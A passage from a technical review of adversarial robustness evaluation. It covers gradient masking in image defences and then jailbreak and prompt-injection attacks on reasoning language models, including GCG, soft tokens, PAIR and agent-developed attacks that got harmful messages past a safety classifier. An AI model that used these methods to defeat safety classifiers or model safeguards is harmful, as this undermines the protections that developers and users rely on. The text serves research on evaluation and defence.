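| Transfer from the networks without the denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

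The Square Attack again exposed the masking with one network, but with the random ensemble it broke only eight more of the 500 images (1.6%) after the gradient attacks. That is within the sampling error and looks like the healthy result for adversarial training. Only the transfer attack, which used neither the denoiser nor the random choice, showed that the true accuracy was at most 18.2%.

RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, had a best CIFAR-10 result of 71.1% at the time. The best of Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles without adversarial training reached 74%, higher than any model on the leaderboard, but an attack that bypassed the denoiser reduced accuracy to 5% or less. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but a researcher could still run AutoAttack on one and publish the result.

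The curve of accuracy against ε revealed the masking. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell quickly as ε grew, but with the denoiser it fell slowly and had not reached zero at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the whole image. Looking for faults in the gradients would not have helped much, because the researchers found no infinite or undefined values over 50 steps of PGD, and the proportion of very small values was similar with and without the denoiser.

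### Generative classifiers, which passed two checks

The ensemble's designers built it to show a weakness in the checks. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) proposed a defence that they intended to work, ran two gradient-free checks on it and still reached the wrong conclusion.

A generative classifier learns how probable an image is within each class and uses Bayes' rule to pick a class, whereas most classifiers compute class scores directly from the image. Li and colleagues built theirs from variational autoencoders, networks that turn an image into a short random code and rebuild the image from it. For each class, the classifier draws ten random codes and combines the results into a score, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time.

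The four variants tested differ in how the code, the image and the label depend on one another. The table shows accuracy under PGD and SPSA on handwritten digits with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs with a limit of 0.05.

| Variant | Digits, PGD | Digits, SPSA | Aeroplanes and frogs, PGD | Aeroplanes and frogs, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
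| GBZ | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| GBY | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |
| GFY | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |

For the other check, Li and colleagues trained substitute networks to copy each classifier, using either its probabilities on the training set or its labels alone. They then tested the classifier on adversarial examples made for the substitutes. For GBZ, the most robust variant, PGD on the classifier itself left 30.8% accuracy on the full set of digits, while the transferred examples left 50.6% and 66.8%. The gradient attack reduced accuracy more in every comparison, and they concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. They did not claim that the classifiers would resist every attack.

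The digit results in the table show why the SPSA check was of little use. PGD reduced GFY's accuracy to 2.3%, but SPSA left it at 55.9%. SPSA missed more than half of the known adversarial examples, and an attack that weak would not have found the ones PGD missed, either. The substitutes had a similar problem. They were ordinary convolutional networks, and Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer fairly well from one generative classifier to another, but not between generative and ordinary classifiers.

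PGD also seems to have missed some adversarial examples. An almost identical attack with momentum reduced GBZ's accuracy on digits to 5.0%, nearly 26 points lower than PGD did.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by attacking just one of the four terms it adds up to score each class. They found that only this term, which measures how well the random code predicts the label, differs much between classes. They ran PGD on it alone, increased the number of random codes from 10 to 100 while computing the attack, and then tested the images on the original model. Accuracy fell below 5% on digits at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

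The full defence also has a detector that rejects images with unusual class probabilities, and it caught 20% of these attacks on digits and 10% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier takes its input from an inner layer of an ordinary network, so Tramèr and colleagues changed each image until that layer's output matched its output for an image of another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

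On digits, the adversarial examples each succeeded on 90% of queries. A higher rate is hard to expect because the model also mislabels unchanged test images 5% to 10% of the time. To confirm that the remaining failures came from the model's randomness, the researchers fixed its random seed. This did not affect the model's accuracy, and PGD then succeeded on every image.

### Defences aimed at query attacks

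A defender can also set out to disrupt query attacks, for example by adding random noise to the scores. Averaging repeated queries undoes this at a cost that an evaluator can calculate. If the noise on the margin has standard deviation σ, the average of n queries has noise of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has noise of σ√(2/n). To be about 98% sure which of two images has the lower margin, the true difference d should be at least twice that:

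n ≥ 8σ² / d²

With noise of 0.5 and a typical improvement of 0.1, the attack needs 200 queries for each candidate image, so a Square Attack of 5,000 steps needs a million queries per attacked image. That may stop a customer of a hosted service, but an evaluator with the weights can run the attack on a few dozen images, or remove the noise and avoid the extra queries. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to average over a defence's randomness and to check that attacks succeed when its random value is fixed.

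If a defense chooses at random among three networks, the evaluator can compute the exact average by running all three for every query. Boytsov and colleagues did not attack their ensemble this way. The ordinary attack left it with 74% accuracy, but each member falls to 1% when attacked on its own, so the averaged attack should bring the ensemble's accuracy well below 74%.

Averaging has to be paired with an attack that can use the average. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages 20 gradients per step, which works if the gradients are sound. Boytsov and colleagues showed this with ensembles of three adversarially trained networks of different architectures and no denoiser. Ordinary PGD left these ensembles with 64% to 67% accuracy, while AutoAttack left them with 29% to 47%, slightly below the individual networks' average under PGD. But averaging doesn't help if the gradients are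 masked, which is why AutoAttack left the denoising ensemble at 90.8%. An attack on that ensemble needs to average scores instead of gradients.

The attacker must also have the right goal. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined adds noise to each image and rejects the image if the scores shift too much, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Its designers had tried PGD with averaging, and most attacks still failed. PGD drives the wrong class's score abnormally high, which triggered the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 10% to 17% of attacks without averaging and none with it.

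Other defenders record each user's recent images and block the account, or return false answers, when many are nearly identical. Every score-based and decision-based attack sends such images, so this defence may be useful against outside attackers. It doesn't change which images fool the model, though, so an evaluator checking a claim of white-box robustness should switch it off. A transfer attack sends each finished image only once, so there is little for the defence to detect.

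Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that white-box defences should avoid randomness wherever possible. They find that making a truly robust defence deterministic makes it easier to evaluate without weakening it. Li and colleagues' generative classifier shows how randomness helps persistent attackers. It sometimes mislabels even an unchanged image, so an attacker can resubmit the same image until the classifier gets it wrong.

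### Testing the attack itself

When a gradient-free attack finds no adversarial examples, the evaluator needs evidence that the attack could have found some. The simplest evidence is a positive control, which means running the attack with the same settings on a model known to be breakable. Carlini and colleagues suggest using the undefended version of the same model, a defence that researchers have already broken, or a model the evaluator has deliberately broken.

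The control has to include any part of the defense that might stop the attack. If Boytsov and colleagues had tested the Square Attack only on a single plain network, where it left 1% accuracy, it would have seemed to work. But on a model that chooses at random among three plain networks, it left 76% accuracy, while PGD left 2%. The Square Attack's result on the ensemble with denoisers is therefore not evidence of robustness.

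Their ImageNet results show how easily a control can go wrong. The Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a random choice among three plain ResNet-18 networks to 2%, but this may not show that the attack overcomes randomness. The ensemble's accuracy was almost the same as a single network's under every attack, both for ResNet-18 and for the three other architectures they tried. The three networks were probably identical or nearly so, which would make the ensemble hardly random.

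In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) build a breakable control out of the defence itself. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed limit ε, and one or more points exactly at the limit.
2. Run them all through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from those at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
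4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original's.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network.

The modified network gives the original image one label and points at the perturbation limit another, so at least one adversarial example must exist. It keeps every layer of the defence except the last, and with them most of whatever makes the defence hard to attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. The test depends only on whether the attack succeeds, so an evaluator can apply it to SPSA or the Square Attack as easily as to PGD.

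Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences involved. One of the two that had not been broken was a training method with a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%, whose evaluation scored 0.04 on the test. The researchers found in its code that the network's normalisation layers kept updating during the attack, so the model changed while it was being attacked. When they froze those layers and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

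The other was a detector of adversarial examples with a claimed accuracy of 99%. Its designers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. For defences like this, the researchers added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one of the two tests by luck, but should not pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on them. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

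Two flawed evaluations also passed the test. In one, the attack aimed away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes on images that the model already got wrong. The test cannot expose this error because the modified network is always right about the original image. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images.

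For this reason the researchers also measure how often random points succeed, given about as many queries as the attack. An evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary closer to the planted examples, which makes lucky hits less likely. On one defence, this lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while a strong one still scored 1.0. The test's ranking matched the results against the real defence, where the weak attacks left 32.32% and 8.16% accuracy and the strong one left 0.71%. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack succeeds nearly every time. If random guessing does about as well at that setting, the attack has failed the test.

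A good attack can fail a test that is too hard. Four of the stronger attacks that broke defences still scored below 0.95, although better attacks on those defences may exist. The method suits networks whose last layer is linear. The researchers adapted it to some other designs, but they say it may be difficult or impossible to adapt to classifiers based on generative models, such as the one that passed Li and colleagues' checks.

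### Can a standard package replace a tailored attack?

Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on every defence.

One defence changes the training loss so that the network places each class near its own fixed target point. This produces extreme scores, as defensive distillation does. Dividing the scores by a constant made attacks work against defensive distillation, but here it only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. An attack that aimed directly at each class's target point reduced it to below 0.5%.

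The other defence combines many networks, each trained to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its code applied two operations that cancel out mathematically but make the gradients numerically unstable. The designers plotted accuracy against ε and took the falling curve as evidence against masking, but accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image plain grey. Removing the operations and attacking each wrong class in turn, with five restarts for each, reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 5%.

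There is still a good case for standard packages. Many of the errors in these evaluations were ordinary, such as too few steps or an unsuitable loss, and a package with fixed settings prevents most of them. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack refuted nearly every claim they tested it on, without any tuning. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, parts of AutoAttack failed the test on two defences but still sharply reduced their measured robustness. Boytsov and colleagues, who documented one of AutoAttack's worst failures, still consider automatic evaluation a useful baseline. A fixed package also makes results comparable between papers, unlike attacks built by different researchers for different defences.

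The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If an attack package breaks an image, the defence does fail on that image, so a package can refute a claim of robustness with little effort. It can't confirm one, because its settings come from experience with earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues say the same of default settings in general, and they warn readers not to follow even their own checklist mindlessly.

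Tramèr and colleagues were writing in 2020 about fixed attack programs. They worked by hand, reading each defence's code, guessing which part was hindering the attack, and writing a new loss for it. Their 13 cases show that running the same attack on every model is not enough, but they don't show that software could never do this work.

Evaluators should focus further work on models whose accuracy stays surprisingly high under the package. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the healthy accuracies given earlier in this section lie between 42% and 61%. A randomized model that keeps 90.8% under AutoAttack at that limit needs a tailored attack before anyone trusts the result.

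## Why gradient attacks say little about reasoning language models

Gradient attacks suit image classifiers because pixels can change by small amounts and a correct label shows whether the attack worked. Language models take text, which can't change by small amounts. The attacker is usually looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model give help its developers trained it to refuse. No correct label shows whether the attack worked, so another model or a person has to judge the answer.

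Reasoning models write a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The chain can be thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and developers can lengthen or shorten it without retraining the model. Some researchers claim that more reasoning makes a model harder to attack.

### The evidence from o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) argued for this claim in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, with different amounts of reasoning. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks or tell them what attacks to expect.

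Many of the tests used arithmetic or competition mathematics. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one, so nobody had to judge whether the attack had worked.

| Attack | Access and feedback | Budget | Result as reasoning increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long prompt full of examples of the wrong behaviour | Text only, no feedback | Length of the prompt | Success fell towards zero on the mathematical tasks |
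| A language model that revises its own attempts | Text only, with a description of each failure | 25 attempts | Success fell on the mathematical tasks, but not on requests for harmful help |
| Soft tokens, which are freely chosen vectors in place of words | White-box, with gradients | Number of vectors, their size and the training steps | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but enough vectors still worked |
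| Instructions hidden in a web page | Text in the page only | Number of hidden instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Forty people writing prompts by hand | Text only, with the model's answers | Not fixed | Average attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest of five reasoning levels to 22.6 at the highest |

Jailbreaks are the most important exception. Automated requests for harmful help succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since the attacker soon learned to remove the harmful intent from its requests, and the judge sometimes counted answers as harmful that may not have broken the model's rules. If so, the success rate reflects the judge's grading as much as the model's robustness. More reasoning did make the models more resistant to a fixed set of 35 published jailbreaks, but those jailbreaks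 could not adapt to the model.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One attack got the model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. At every setting but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model was sometimes stuck in unproductive loops.

Soft tokens are the only attack in the table that uses the model's gradients. Without a limit on their size, a few of them succeed nearly every time. With a limit, more reasoning helped the model, but the researchers were less sure that a better attack would fail, because the limit also makes the search harder.

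### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They set the length of the reasoning to budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, either cutting the chain off at the budget or making the model continue until it reached it. The table gives the approximate share of attacks that individual models resisted.

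| Test | What counts as a failure | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input) | The answer follows the instruction | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Prompt extraction (getting the model to reveal a secret) | The answer contains the secret | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | The answer complies | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt injection | The reasoning contains the unwanted content | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | Below 20% |

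The first three rows agree with the o1 results, including the lack of improvement on harmful requests. In the last row, the attacker can read the reasoning, and the effect reverses. Wu and colleagues explain why. If every token in the chain has at least a small probability p of being something the attacker wants, the probability that a chain of L tokens contains one is

P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at one in 10,000, that is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

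The reversal follows partly from how they measured failure, since a longer chain can only give unwanted content more chances to appear. The reversal matters most when the attacker wants information, such as a secret. An attacker who wants to change the final answer gains little from reading a chain that ends in the correct one. But hiding the chain does not always help, because some models use tools while they reason and can do damage before they answer.

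None of these tests involved searching for an attack against the particular model. Wu and colleagues used fixed collections of prompts, so their results show how well a model resists existing prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the model could do better.

### White-box attacks on images

Some language models also accept images, which lets an attacker use PGD. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had built to fool a different model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning. They propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps only if the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training.

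They tested it with white-box PGD on three related models that had different amounts of adversarial training. These were not reasoning models, so the researchers added computation by repeating a prompt instruction to trust a written description over the image. The table shows the average number of PGD steps an attack needed, with a limit of 100.

| Model | Adversarial training | ε = 16/255, no instruction | ε = 16/255, five repeats | ε = 64/255, no instruction | ε = 64/255, five repeats |
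|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | No success | No success | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The repeated instruction helped the robust models much more than the undefended one. But needing more steps only makes an attack slower, and 100 steps may be too few for PGD to converge.

McDonald and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, on strong image attacks transferred from other models. Thousands of tokens of reasoning improved its accuracy significantly only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. The results for text are more encouraging, but the gradient attacks on text are much weaker.

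### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient attack on text. GCG adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, to a request the model would refuse. Its loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount, as PGD does with a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change one token in a 20-token suffix, far too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would lower the loss most and makes a shortlist for each position. It then picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. After 500 steps, it has tested 256,000 candidates.

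The attack uses the gradient only to narrow the search, then runs the model to choose which token swap to keep. The gradient can give a poor estimate of a swap's effect because it describes a tiny change to the current token, and a swap is a large change.

GCG was a big improvement on earlier attacks, but its results varied even between ordinary chat models. When Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request, they succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix optimised for 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new requests to the Llama model. A suffix that works for many requests is also a valid attack on each of them, so the separate searches should have done at least as well. The two tests used different requests, but the 28-point gap suggests that the separate searches missed many suffixes that would have worked.

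### Three kinds of masking in a reasoning model

The three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image defences have rough counterparts in reasoning models. This is an inference from how the models work, and it applies even to models with no added defence.

| Kind of obfuscated gradient | Counterpart in a reasoning model | How an attacker can work around it |
|---|---|---|
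| Shattered | Text consists of separate tokens | Use gradients only to shortlist swaps, as GCG does |
| Stochastic | The model picks each token of its reasoning at random, according to its probabilities | Average over many chains, or fix one chain in advance |
| Vanishing or exploding | The model runs once per token, and each token becomes part of the next input | Fix the chain, so that one run covers all of it |

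*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) supports the second row. It explains that an attacker can't send a gradient from the judge back to the prompt because "the target's discrete sampling blocks gradients". This applies to any language model that samples its answer. GCG avoids the problem by choosing the opening words of the answer in advance and computing their probability directly.

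That shortcut works less well when a long chain comes before the answer. Let x be the prompt, r a chain of reasoning, and a the answer the attacker wants. The probability of that answer is

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

The sum covers every chain the model might write, so the attacker has to estimate it from a sample. Its gradient is the average, over sampled chains, of

P(a | x, r) · ∇[ log P(r | x) + log P(a | x, r) ]

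A chain that ends in a refusal has a P(a | x, r) near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimated gradient. If only one chain in 1,000 leads to the answer the attacker wants, a sample of 20 chains will contain no such chain 98% of the time. The estimated gradient will then be close to zero, even if a better prompt exists.

Running the model's reasoning for every candidate also takes a lot of compute. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each of GCG's 256,000 candidates, one attack would take 512 million tokens. Fixing the chain of thought avoids this, but a suffix that works with one chain may fail when the model writes another. Zaremba and colleagues sampled chains first for their soft-token attack, then trained the vectors to make those chains and the attacker's target answer more likely.

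The third counterpart, to vanishing gradients, is the weakest. Random token sampling stops the gradient before it can vanish over a long chain, and fixing the chain also removes the repeated runs. An attacker is therefore more likely to have trouble with discrete text and random sampling than with vanishing gradients.

### Why a failed text attack is ambiguous

PGD breaks nearly every image on an undefended classifier, so if it fails on a defended one, the evaluator can suspect either real robustness or masking. If GCG fails on a language model, another possible explanation is that the attack is too weak to break even a vulnerable model.

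If an attack breaks 99% of the targets that can be broken, its failure on a target raises the odds that the target is robust by a factor of 1/0.01 = 100. For an attack that breaks 56% of them, the factor is only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, shortly before GCG appeared. Two earlier attacks, ARCA and GBDA, had made the chat model Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers searched by brute force for inputs that made GPT-2, a small model, produce an unlikely word. They then ran the attacks on the same task, knowing that a solution existed.

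ARCA solved 11.1% of these tasks and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. PGD on images succeeded every time against models that combined a language model with an image encoder, including one built on Vicuna. The earlier failures on text were therefore poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, and GCG soon did.

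But GCG did not solve the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe optimisation over text as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". They contrast this with images, where automated attacks outperformed people and reliably found the worst case. The best attacks on language models often come from human experts. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper on adaptive attacks, also calls current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommends methods that work directly on text.

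Removing the limit on the attacker is a useful test of attacks on images, but it doesn't help here. Jailbreak evaluations rarely limit the prompt, and Rando and colleagues note that an unlimited attacker can do trivial things, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt. Success of that kind doesn't show that the attack works.

### Does GCG fail because larger models are more robust?

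Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three models of different sizes in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model. The table shows the attack success rates as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful requests | Coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
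| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

They concluded that larger models are more robust to direct gradient attacks, probably because their loss is more complicated and harder to optimise. That would explain why the search fails, but it is no reason to think there are fewer jailbreaks to find.

They also tried only 20,000 candidates (200 steps of 100 each), about a thirteenth of the original GCG budget. A larger model may need a longer search. The three models also come from different developers and differ in safety training, and only one reasons at length, so the results cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of training and reasoning.

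The figures show only that GCG with this budget worked much less well on GPT-OSS-20B than on the two small models. To judge whether GPT-OSS-20B was robust, the researchers would have needed to run a gradient-free attack on the same models. Robustness would have been more plausible if that attack had also failed on GPT-OSS-20B, whereas a success would have shown that the 4.0% reflected GCG's weakness.

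### AI agents found stronger gradient attacks

*Claudini* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the attacks. It used AI agents to improve gradient attacks on language models. Each agent received the code and results of more than 30 existing methods, then wrote a new one and tested it with a fixed amount of computation, repeating this about 100 times.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attacker tried to get harmful messages past it. Given the same amount of computation, the best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 new requests, and the best methods from two separate runs of the agents succeeded on 75% and 80%.

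The model was the same throughout, so the rise came entirely from the attack. The best earlier method missed at least 32.5 percentage points of the model's vulnerability. The 80% figure may overestimate success on other requests, because the best method from each run was chosen by its success on these same 40 requests. Each success is still a jailbreak of the request on which it occurred.

The agents' methods also carried over to a different kind of model. The agents developed some of the methods by trying to make three unrelated models output random strings. They then used these methods for prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after an automated search for better settings.

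Most of the improvement came from combining known techniques and tuning them. When one agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best attack was much weaker than when it had the full library. The earlier methods evidently could have been made much stronger, so their failures on other models are weak evidence that those models are robust.

The Safeguard result provides less evidence about reasoning, because the attack aimed to make the model skip its random chain of reasoning and declare the message safe. The result shows that gradients can be useful against a reasoning model, but not that they help once the model has reasoned at length.

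### Comparing a defended model with an undefended one

GCG performs poorly on text in general, so a low success rate on a defended model can't show that the defence masks its gradients. An evaluator can account for this by also running GCG on the same model without the defence. A second attack that uses no gradients then shows whether the defence makes jailbreaks rarer or only harder for GCG to find.

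Let G₀ be the gradient attack's success rate on the undefended version and G₁ its rate on the defended version. Let F₀ and F₁ be the same rates for the gradient-free attack. The share of its success that each attack keeps is

g = G₁ / G₀  and  f = F₁ / F₀

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 requests. GCG breaks 120 of them without the defence and 6 with it, so g is 5%. A gradient-free attack breaks 160 without the defence and 112 with it, so f is 70%. Someone who ran only GCG would report that the defence had cut the attack success rate from 60% to 3%. The gradient-free attack shows that the rate is still at least 56%.

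| Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps little of its success | Keeps most of it | The defence mainly stops the gradient attack, perhaps by masking. Use the gradient-free figure. |
| Keeps little | Keeps little | The defence may work, or both attacks may be too weak for it. Raise both budgets and try an adaptive attack. |
| Keeps most | Keeps little | The gradients are usable, and the defence disrupts the other attack. Use the gradient figure. |
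| Keeps most | Keeps most | The defence adds little. |
| Hardly works without the defence | Any result | The gradient attack has failed its control, so the comparison says nothing about masking. |

Comparing the percentage points lost would be misleading, because an attack that starts at a 20% success rate can lose at most 20 points, even if the defence stops it completely. The proportion of successes lost also becomes unreliable when the starting rate is very low. With a 4% success rate on 200 requests, a drop from eight successes to two could be chance. The evaluator should strengthen the gradient attack until it succeeds on a good share of requests against the undefended version, then use the same settings on the defended one.

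The comparison also works request by request. The most informative requests are those on which GCG succeeds without the defence and the gradient-free attack succeeds with it. If GCG fails on most of these with the defence on, it no longer finds jailbreaks for requests that can still be jailbroken.

Another possible cause, besides masking, is that the defence has learned to recognise the gibberish GCG tends to produce. To isolate the role of the gradients, an evaluator can run GCG twice on each version, once with its usual shortlists and once with random ones, testing the same number of candidates each time. If the usual shortlists beat random ones on the undefended version but not on the defended version, the gradients have stopped being useful.

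In the claim about reasoning, the defence being tested is the reasoning itself. The evaluator can use Wu and colleagues' method to give one model a short reasoning chain and then a long one, and run both attacks at each length. Both attacks should use the same requests, the same judge and the same number of sampled answers for each final prompt, since a model that samples its answers may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time.

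*All you need to break LLMs* compares GCG with gradient-free attacks on a Llama model and three hardened versions of it. On the hardened versions, GCG lost far more of its success than the strongest gradient-free attack did. The paper also notes that language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack yet, so the evaluator has to choose both the gradient attack and the gradient-free one.

### When only an API is available

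Many models are available only through an API, a service that accepts prompts and returns answers. An outside evaluator then has no gradients and usually no undefended version, so they can't make the comparison. They can still show that the gradient-free attack can work and give it enough attempts.

The positive control should be an open reasoning model that other attacks have already broken, preferably with similar safety training and a similar amount of reasoning. The evaluator should use the same settings and judge for both models. If the attack breaks the open model, its failure on the API model is some evidence that the API model is robust, though weaker evidence than a control on the same model would give.

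The evaluator should also raise the query budget and plot the attack success rate against it. Zaremba and colleagues gave their automated attacker 25 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, the attacker would succeed on about 5% of requests within 25 attempts and 63% within 500. As with image attacks, a flat curve near zero is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack has succeeded on the positive control.

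Rando and colleagues warn that companies update their models without announcing it, so a long series of queries may test more than one version. A drop in the attack's success rate partway through may then come from an update. Repeating some of the first prompts at the end, including a few that succeeded, can reveal such a change.

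## Automated query attacks on language models

Comparing a defended model with an undefended one works only if the gradient-free attack is strong, and an evaluator who has only an API depends on that attack entirely. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes the successful automated attacks on language models as one loop:

1. Propose candidate prompts.
2. Score them by running them on the target.
3. Select the most promising ones.
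4. Update the candidates, or the model that writes them, and repeat.

Image attacks such as the Square Attack follow the same loop, and so does GCG, with gradients deciding which swaps to propose.

The gradient-free attacks on language models differ in what they read from the target and how much they learn from it.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | What the attacker learns from | Closest image attack |
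|---|---|---|---|
| Random search on token probabilities | The probability of a chosen opening | Whether each change raised that probability | Square Attack |
| A language model that rewrites prompts | The answer | Earlier attempts at the same request | Boundary Attack |
| A trained attacker model | The answer, sometimes token probabilities | Attempts at many requests | None |
| Best-of-N sampling | The answer | Nothing | Random points within the limit |

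A judge that gives answers a graded score can distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal, so an attacker who sees only the target's answers can search much as a score-based attacker does. The attack is still decision-based, because the target returns only its answers.

### Random search and the choice of score

In the text version of the Square Attack, the attacker picks an opening for the target's reply that signals agreement, changes the prompt at random, and keeps each change that makes the opening more probable. This requires an API that returns token probabilities. GCG's loss also measures the probability of a chosen opening, so both attacks can fail by getting the target to start agreeing without going on to help.

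Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, measured how much the score that guides an attack's search matters. Their attack searches over small changes to a request's wording, with at most 1,000 queries per request. They ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful requests, changing only the score.

| Score | What it needs from the target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random number | Nothing | 1% |
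| How many of the request's words appear in the answer | The answer | 2% |
| Probability of an agreeing opening | Token probabilities | 8% |
| Harmfulness of the whole answer, rated by a small model | The answer | 59% |

The search that used token probabilities did far worse than the one that rated whole answers. This doesn't contradict the subset argument, because an attacker who can read token probabilities can also read the answer. The 8% reflects a poor choice of score. The search method also matters. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, broke only 5% of the requests with the harmfulness score and the same query limit.

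The full attack also beat GCG on all five chat models the team tested, none of which had an added defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded on 30% of requests, while the best single prompt from the gradient-free search succeeded on 66%. A gap between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can therefore appear even when nobody has altered the gradients, so an evaluator should compare what share of its success each attack keeps when the defence is added.

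### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

Some attacks use a language model to write the prompts. In PAIR, a widely used example, the attacker model reads the target's answer and a judge's score after each attempt, then tries again. A typical run has 30 parallel conversations of three rounds each, or 90 queries per request.

The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* uses up to 800 queries. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts and prompts a language model to improve on a sample of them. A second model, the critic, comments on each result and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers added the critic because a search that only recorded success or failure could not measure progress and would be close to random.

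Best-of-N sampling uses no feedback from the target model. The attacker sends N random variations of a prompt and succeeds if any of them works. It is a useful baseline because an adaptive attack that does no better with the same number of queries has gained nothing from feedback.

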